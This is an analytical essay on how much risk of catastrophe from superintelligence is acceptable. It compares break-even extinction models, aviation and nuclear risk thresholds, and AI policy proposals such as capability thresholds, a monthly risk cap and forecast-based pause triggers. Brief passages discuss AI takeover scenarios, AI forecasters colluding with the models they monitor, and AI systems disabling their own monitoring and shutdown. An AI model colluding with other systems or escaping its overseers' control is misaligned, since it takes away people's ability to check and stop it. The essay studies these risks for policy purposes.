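In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to the whole approach of Bostrom's paper. He is especially surprised that it ignores future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about them. Bostrom says openly that he leaves them for later work. Haggstrom doesn't accept this as an excuse, because policymakers may use the results before anyone extends the analysis to future generations.

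The 97% calculation leaves out future people, and including them greatly lowers the break-even probability of extinction. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would last another 10,000 years at its present size. Future people would then live a total of 10,000 years for every person alive today. If superintelligence affected those lives only by risking extinction, the break-even probability would be 1 − 10,040/11,400, or about 12%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it would be 0.14%.

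But superintelligence might also improve those later lives. If it made each future year twice as valuable, the break-even probability for the 10,000-year case would be 53%. Jones finds a similar split when the model gives much more weight to the distant future. When the formula caps a year's value at 7 and AI brings infinite wealth, the break-even probability falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality. If AI halves mortality, the break-even probability rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

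If the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, concern for future generations doesn't always favour caution. That concern is a much stronger reason to delay, when delay is possible. People born in a thousand years would lose almost nothing if superintelligence arrived 15 years later, but they would never exist if a hasty launch caused extinction.

### Deaths that happen together

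Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that allowing for this would lower the acceptable risk.

A critic of Bostrom's paper described a hypothetical technology that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% about 1,400 years of life each. Judged only by life expectancy, this is as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance that everyone gets those years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this technology to the gamble, because the survivors could have children, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous.

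Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable and explain why someone might accept the gamble but reject the massacre. They also imply that average life expectancy leaves out things that matter a great deal, so it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

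### Consent

The comparison with surgery is weakened by the fact that patients consent to operations, while nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want superintelligence built. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though at least one of his readers said they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%.

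Polls suggest that developers don't have public agreement to build superintelligence in the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll doesn't measure how much risk they would accept, since people may differ about what counts as safe.

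Those who want to proceed can reply that delay is also imposed on people who haven't agreed to it. A person with a fatal illness might accept a 10% risk for the chance of a cure, and a ban would prevent that. But launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who are healthy and content, whereas a delay leaves people with the illnesses they would have had anyway. So the obligation to get consent seems to me greater for those who want to launch. A rule that nobody could ever act without a global vote would be hard to defend, but a company's own judgement that the average person would benefit falls well short of consent.

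### Who gains

Even among people alive today, the break-even probability varies widely. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone who expects another 60 should accept only 25%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight usually makes the best launch date earlier. Jones likewise finds that poor people should accept more risk for economic growth than rich people, because extra consumption does them more good.

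The argument that the poor and the sick should want superintelligence soon fails if they can't afford its treatments. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400-year lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, average remaining life would be 176 years. The break-even probability of catastrophe based on that average would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years. Bostrom leaves out most questions about who would receive the gains.

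People might also live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with weaker AI, could raise average remaining life to 1,000 years, superintelligence would add only 400 more, and the break-even probability would drop from 97% to 29%. Slower ageing would also make waiting safer. In the timing example, cutting personal mortality from 2.5% to 0.25% a year changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting about ten years. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but doubts that one will come quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. The same delays would presumably slow many of the treatments that a superintelligence invented.

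### Personal limits

Some people simply state how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a post he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI, he says it might be as high as 2%, so the required chance of success would be 98%. A 2% risk is several thousand times Compton's reported limit of three in a million.

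Readers confused this limit, the highest risk Aaronson would accept, with an estimate of the actual risk. When one asked for his estimate, he also put it at about 2%, the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that the race would play a central part in *saving* humanity, and favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". New evidence about AI should change the estimate, but it is a reason to change the limit only if it also changes what people stand to gain.

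### Rival states

A state that fears falling behind has a different break-even probability from humanity as a whole. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each either race to build superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that people lose control, which harms both states equally.

Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leading state would win 73% of the time if both did the same. In one of the paper's settings, the leader can raise its chance to 92% by racing while its rival pauses. The trailing state can raise its own from 27% to 62%. Because it gains more, the trailing state should tolerate more danger. The model fixes the risk and asks how bad losing control would have to be before each state preferred to pause. The same equations can also give a break-even probability. If losing control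 is ten times as bad as a safe win is good, and racing always gives the same advantage, each state should pause when the risk from racing is above these levels:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Trailing state | 5.2% | 19% |

If the risk of catastrophe is below 5.2%, both states race. Between 5.2% and 7.8%, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would otherwise race. Above 7.8%, the leading state should pause whatever its rival does, and the trailing state should then pause too. A larger lead can also create a range of risk in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes more attractive to both states if the loser would still share in the benefits.

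Racing in this example only changes which state wins. The two states together gain nothing from it, so their joint break-even probability is zero. Each may still find it rational to accept a risk of several per cent, which is a strong argument for an agreement between them. The model makes an agreement look easier than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes the danger completely and that each state makes a single choice, and it ignores whether either state could check that the other had paused. The main lesson is that a pause can be in a state's own interest if it believes that losing control is likely enough and bad enough.

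### Paying to lower the risk

People who decide to build superintelligence can still choose how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual output per person of about $85,000.

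How much to spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This assumes that people value only their own lives. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share of output to spend rises to 29.5%.

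Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for large spending is therefore strong if safety research works reasonably well, but much weaker if it does little to reduce the risk.

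These results also mean that a risk below the break-even probability may not be worth taking until cheaper or faster ways of reducing it have run out. A 1% risk is below most of the break-even probabilities in these models, yet in the main example people should still give up almost a sixth of their income for a decade to remove a third of that risk. Waiting is another way to reduce the risk, but the models can give wrong answers about when to wait. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code he had used to calculate the best length for a pause. With the corrected code, pausing came out as the better choice in cases that the original had got wrong.

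## Risk thresholds in aviation, nuclear power and AI

An AI developer that relies on a break-even calculation chooses the assumptions and so, in effect, sets its own limit on risk. For aircraft and nuclear reactors, regulators set the limits before anyone applies to fly or to generate power. These limits, called *risk thresholds*, are the maximum allowed probabilities of a harm of a given size. No regulator has set one for advanced AI, and the most specific proposal so far would allow a far higher risk than either industry accepts.

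### One in a billion per flight-hour

In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised aircraft makers that any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. According to European guidance, this figure was derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion for each.

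Manufacturers use calculations to show that they meet the limit. If each of two independent flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. For software, they require more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of an error become worse. They don't ask for the probability of a software error, because they don't trust anyone's estimate of it. Aviation's best-known risk threshold therefore doesn't cover software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI system.

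### Reactors and the duty to go further

The usual targets for existing nuclear reactors are core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation and a large release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. For new designs, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency called in 1999 for core damage to be ten times rarer. Under goals that American regulators adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile of it already face.

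Civil reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the target rate of one per 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since some of those years came before the targets and the three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, but a plant's actual risk can still exceed the target when its calculated risk does not.

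British regulators use two limits to judge the annual risk of death that a plant poses to any member of the public. They treat a risk above one in 10,000 as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

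Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people by one in 100,000. Over 40 years it would save 0.04 lives in expectation, worth £80,000 at £2 million per life. An operator who only compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay £150,000 for it. But if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator has to pay. This duty gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk once they are below the limit, which a threshold alone does not.

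### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Regulators usually require accidents with more deaths to be rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths once in ten million years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Under the Dutch guidance, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, so it must cause fewer deaths per year on average.

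Countries disagree widely about the acceptable probability of a catastrophic accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator copying another industry's limit would have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

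None of these limits was meant for extinction. The British figure of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. For an event that kills eight billion people, the same number of expected deaths would mean a limit of about one in 800 billion per year, and the Dutch rule would be far stricter. Nobody could show that an AI company, or almost any other human activity, met such a limit. Still, the calculation shows how far the figures people discuss for AI are from ordinary safety practice.

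### Why the limits work, and when they don't

Aircraft engineers know most of the ways an airliner can fail, and airlines have records of how often each pump, sensor and actuator has failed. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground all those already in service. If any of these is missing, the risk threshold becomes much weaker, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new control system reacted to bad data from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and correct it within seconds. It therefore didn't class the malfunction as catastrophic, so the one in a billion limit on catastrophic failures never applied. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its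 lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash, for 20 months in the United States.

An AI regulator would start in a worse position. Researchers don't have a list of the ways in which people could lose control of an AI system, and an AI model has no components with known failure rates. AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a meeting on risk thresholds during the 2025 AI Action Summit. Its summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. But engineers built reactors with familiar pumps, valves and pipes, and could estimate the whole plant's risk of failure from the records of those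 parts.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They still want companies and, above all, governments to set risk thresholds, and to use them mainly to choose *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Testing whether a model has an ability is far easier than estimating the probability of a disaster.

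The method has three steps: decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how an AI system could cause the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose a government will accept at most a one in 10,000 yearly chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Analysts think 20 groups a year would try, and that a model able to guide a novice would give each a 0.1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the model would add a risk of 2% a year. The capability threshold is then the ability to guide a novice, and a company may release a model with that ability only if its safeguards stop at least 99.5% of attempts. If the analysts expected 200 groups instead, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99.95%.

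Koessler and colleagues give good reasons to begin by setting a limit on risk. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate ten times more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. If it decides how much risk is acceptable only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to invent cheaper safeguards. However, the method is much easier to apply to biological weapons, where analysts can describe each step of an attack, than to loss of control, where a large part of the risk may come from steps nobody has thought of.

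The effect of a risk limit depends on its scope as well as its level. The FAA once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a combined limit is harder to evade by dividing one danger into several. Koessler and colleagues also warn about measuring only the risk that one company adds. Suppose three companies together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and it would fall only to 9% if any one of them stopped. Each company adds one percentage point, so all three would meet a 1% limit on added risk.

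In autumn 2024 the OECD and several research groups put 98 statements about thresholds to experts in government, business, universities and civil society. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Respondents generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them, that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, and that a company that exceeds one should say so publicly. They also expected companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below the limit. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, or on what else a company should have to do after exceeding one. The researchers did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so the results can't count as an endorsement of them.

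### What Europe and the developers require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a public rule. It puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computing is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it works as a first filter. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. The Act itself is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

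A company that signs the code must consider four dangers, including loss of control. For each, it must define measurable tiers of risk and explain in advance which it would accept. It must also leave a safety margin, and hold back or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable. Under the code, companies should define the tiers by what a model can do, and may include probability estimates. Each company chooses its own tiers, so European law in effect requires a company to set a limit and keep to it, without specifying the limit.

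At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by a model's capabilities, and the main developers chose capabilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model with "High" ability in an area such as cyberattacks needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

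### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

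Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be more dangerous. But it promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals would create the danger anyway, both its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve.

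The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI's point and Mowshowitz's objection both seem fair. The FAA's limits don't put an airline at a competitive disadvantage, because its competitors have to follow them too. Anthropic concludes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

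The new policy also replaced detailed safety levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the published ratings are words such as "low".

The threshold for automated AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, was first seriously tested in November 2026. If models would normally become nine times more efficient to train in a year, counting extra computing power, a doubled pace would make them 81 times more efficient. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. On 9 November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, because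 of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had also admitted to noticing an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, but outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Crossing the threshold commits the company to more ambitious security research, fuller records of its AI development, systematic checks on its models and outside review of its reports, but it doesn't stop anything by itself.

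Anthropic held back a model later that month because the company itself judged that the safeguards were not ready. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory. He also suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause in training is warranted. Such a centre would act like an aviation regulator, which is the one part of the aviation system that AI could adopt without better science.

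### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government eventually limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees would each estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and cap it for every company, for example at 1% per month.

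A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the limit of one in a billion applies to a single kind of failure. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is one in ten million, and the cap is about 140 times that. But the comparison also leaves out that an air crash kills at most a few hundred people, nearly all of whom chose to fly. In about seven hours, one company at the cap would impose as much risk as British regulators would normally let a plant impose on a member of the public in a year.

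Because the cap limits risk per month, the total depends on how many companies there are and how long they continue:

| Time at the cap | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 17 months | 16% | 40% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The AI Futures Project agrees that its cap of 1% risk per company per month is "enormously high". It chose the number by asking how far the United States could lower the risk by acting alone without falling behind China. In its example, companies moving at full speed take a year and a half to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group estimates that a well-run system of assessments could lower this to about 40%, which is roughly 1% per company per month when spread over three companies and about a year and a half. The group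 adds that even 1% might be very hard to achieve, because a company would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected. If China regulated too, the cap could be lower.

So the 1% is an estimate of what one country could achieve, and it is very little help in deciding what risk anyone should accept. A 40% risk is well above what wealth alone could justify in Jones's models. If the alternative is 75%, a cap that lowers the risk to 40% saves an enormous number of lives in expectation. But once the figure is in law, companies are likely to treat it as permission, and they would have no reason to go below it unless the law added something like the British duty to keep reducing the risk.

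Limiting only the monthly rate also allows the total risk to grow if the dangerous period gets longer. If caution stretches that period from 18 months to 30, three companies that each average a 1% risk a month create a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, they would have to average about 0.57%. A government that cares about the total should limit the risk for the whole period, with a monthly cap to prevent anyone from taking all of the allowed risk at once.

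Experience also could not show whether the assessors were right. A year without catastrophe would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the true risk were 1% a month as if it were 5%. The AI Futures Project lists other weaknesses: companies would put pressure on the assessors, a hostile government could use a subjective rating to punish a company it disliked, and the moment of takeover is hard to define. Defining it as the point when the "CEO can no longer turn off their own datacenter" is vague, while defining it as a billion deaths would place it long after anyone could intervene.

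The group therefore suggests starting with rules that are easier to check. For example, the government could order a temporary pause, or require companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. It could also bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Auditors could check compliance with these rules much more reliably than they could check a probability. But the rules would slow a safe project as much as a dangerous one, and the fixed shares of computing power would gain most of the extra time early on, when the group thinks it is least valuable.

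### Whether a ceiling and a deadline can both hold

A country that caps monthly risk also wants to avoid falling behind, and these aims may conflict. The economist Li Gan examines this conflict in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. In the paper, a regulator promises to cap monthly risk and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. It must make both promises before it knows how much protection safety research provides.

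Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30. Gan sets the risk ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that ceiling, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, and the developers devote all their computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work then takes at least 17 months, which is within the deadline. If research is only half as productive, the work takes at least 34 months, and the developers must either miss the deadline or exceed the ceiling. No policy can meet both if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level.

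Keeping them in practice takes more than that, because a developer also needs computing power to build the AI model. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Developers do only safety research for a year, then carry out the development they would have done at full speed, a year late. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year, so development that would have taken half of their computers now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months, which loses 13% of the value of five years of service.

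This result is more hopeful than the 40% in the original example, but it depends on an assumption that is easy to doubt. In the model, much of the safety research takes place while AI is still at its starting level, and what developers learn then protects people equally well against the far more capable systems that follow. If some of those lessons stop applying, the policy needs more productive research to succeed. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rule and doesn't model how a rival would respond. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense. Until somebody does, a government that announces both a ceiling and a deadline should also say which it will give up if it can't keep both.

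### Forecasts as a trigger

With capability thresholds, a dangerous ability may appear before anyone tests for it. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes acting on predictions instead. A public agency would run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would predict the probability of specific disasters over periods of one month to a year if current plans went ahead. If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause until it fell back below that level.

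An ordinary forecast of the risk of disaster may be low only because the forecaster expects governments to step in. Asking what will happen *if current plans continue* avoids this problem. The proposal also includes a condition for ending a pause, which many calls for a halt lack. But a regulator can't tell from a forecast of disaster under current plans which intervention would prevent it.

In June 2026 Abaluck found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. The models were still improving, and under the proposal superforecasters would add less frequent forecasts until the models caught up. Abaluck would first test the system on questions about frequent events, such as when a model will be released or how it will score on a future benchmark. Success on these questions would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that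 the forecasts of extinction were any good.

The forecasters might also collude with the models they monitor, or developers might hide information from them. Abaluck suggests using several models from different sources, keeping their identities secret from developers, and severely penalizing concealment. But the same models would be assessing the risk and helping to create it, so a shared flaw could affect both.

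Abaluck does not specify the level of the trigger, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within the next year would clearly call for immediate regulatory action. A single company that stayed at the AI Futures Project's proposed legal cap for a year would create a risk of 11%, which is close to Abaluck's example. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the AI Futures Project counts permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

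### Gaming, false precision and hidden risks

A company whose permission depends on its risk estimate will try to get a low one, and can do so without lying. Suppose the estimate is the product of three uncertain factors and comes to 1.3% a month. If the company's analysts lower each factor by a tenth, which nobody could prove wrong, the estimate falls to 0.95%, below the cap. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that none of them knows how their answer affects the total, and having regulators make their own estimates. Both measures would help, unless the assessors and regulators all rely on evidence that the company has selected.

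Risk estimates can also look more certain than they are. In 1975 a large American study calculated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Although the estimate was unreliable, the work of calculating it had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as a larger danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 happened in roughly that way.

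This is the best argument for requiring risk estimates for AI, even though nobody should trust them to within a factor of ten. Without estimates, nobody can add up the risks from different releases, either. If three companies each release ten models a year and each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3% a year, even though each release could honestly be rated "low".

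The precision an estimate needs depends on how the regulator uses it. If a low estimate is enough to get permission, small errors and small deceptions matter a great deal. It is safer for the regulator to stop a project when the estimate is high, but not to approve one just because the estimate is low. Assessors would publish a range and the regulator would act on the upper end, although this would sometimes stop projects that were safe. A company below the limit would still have to meet requirements that don't depend on an estimate, just as an aircraft maker may not rely on a single part whose failure would be catastrophic. One such requirement could be that no single AI system can disable both the monitoring of its behaviour and the means of shutting it down.
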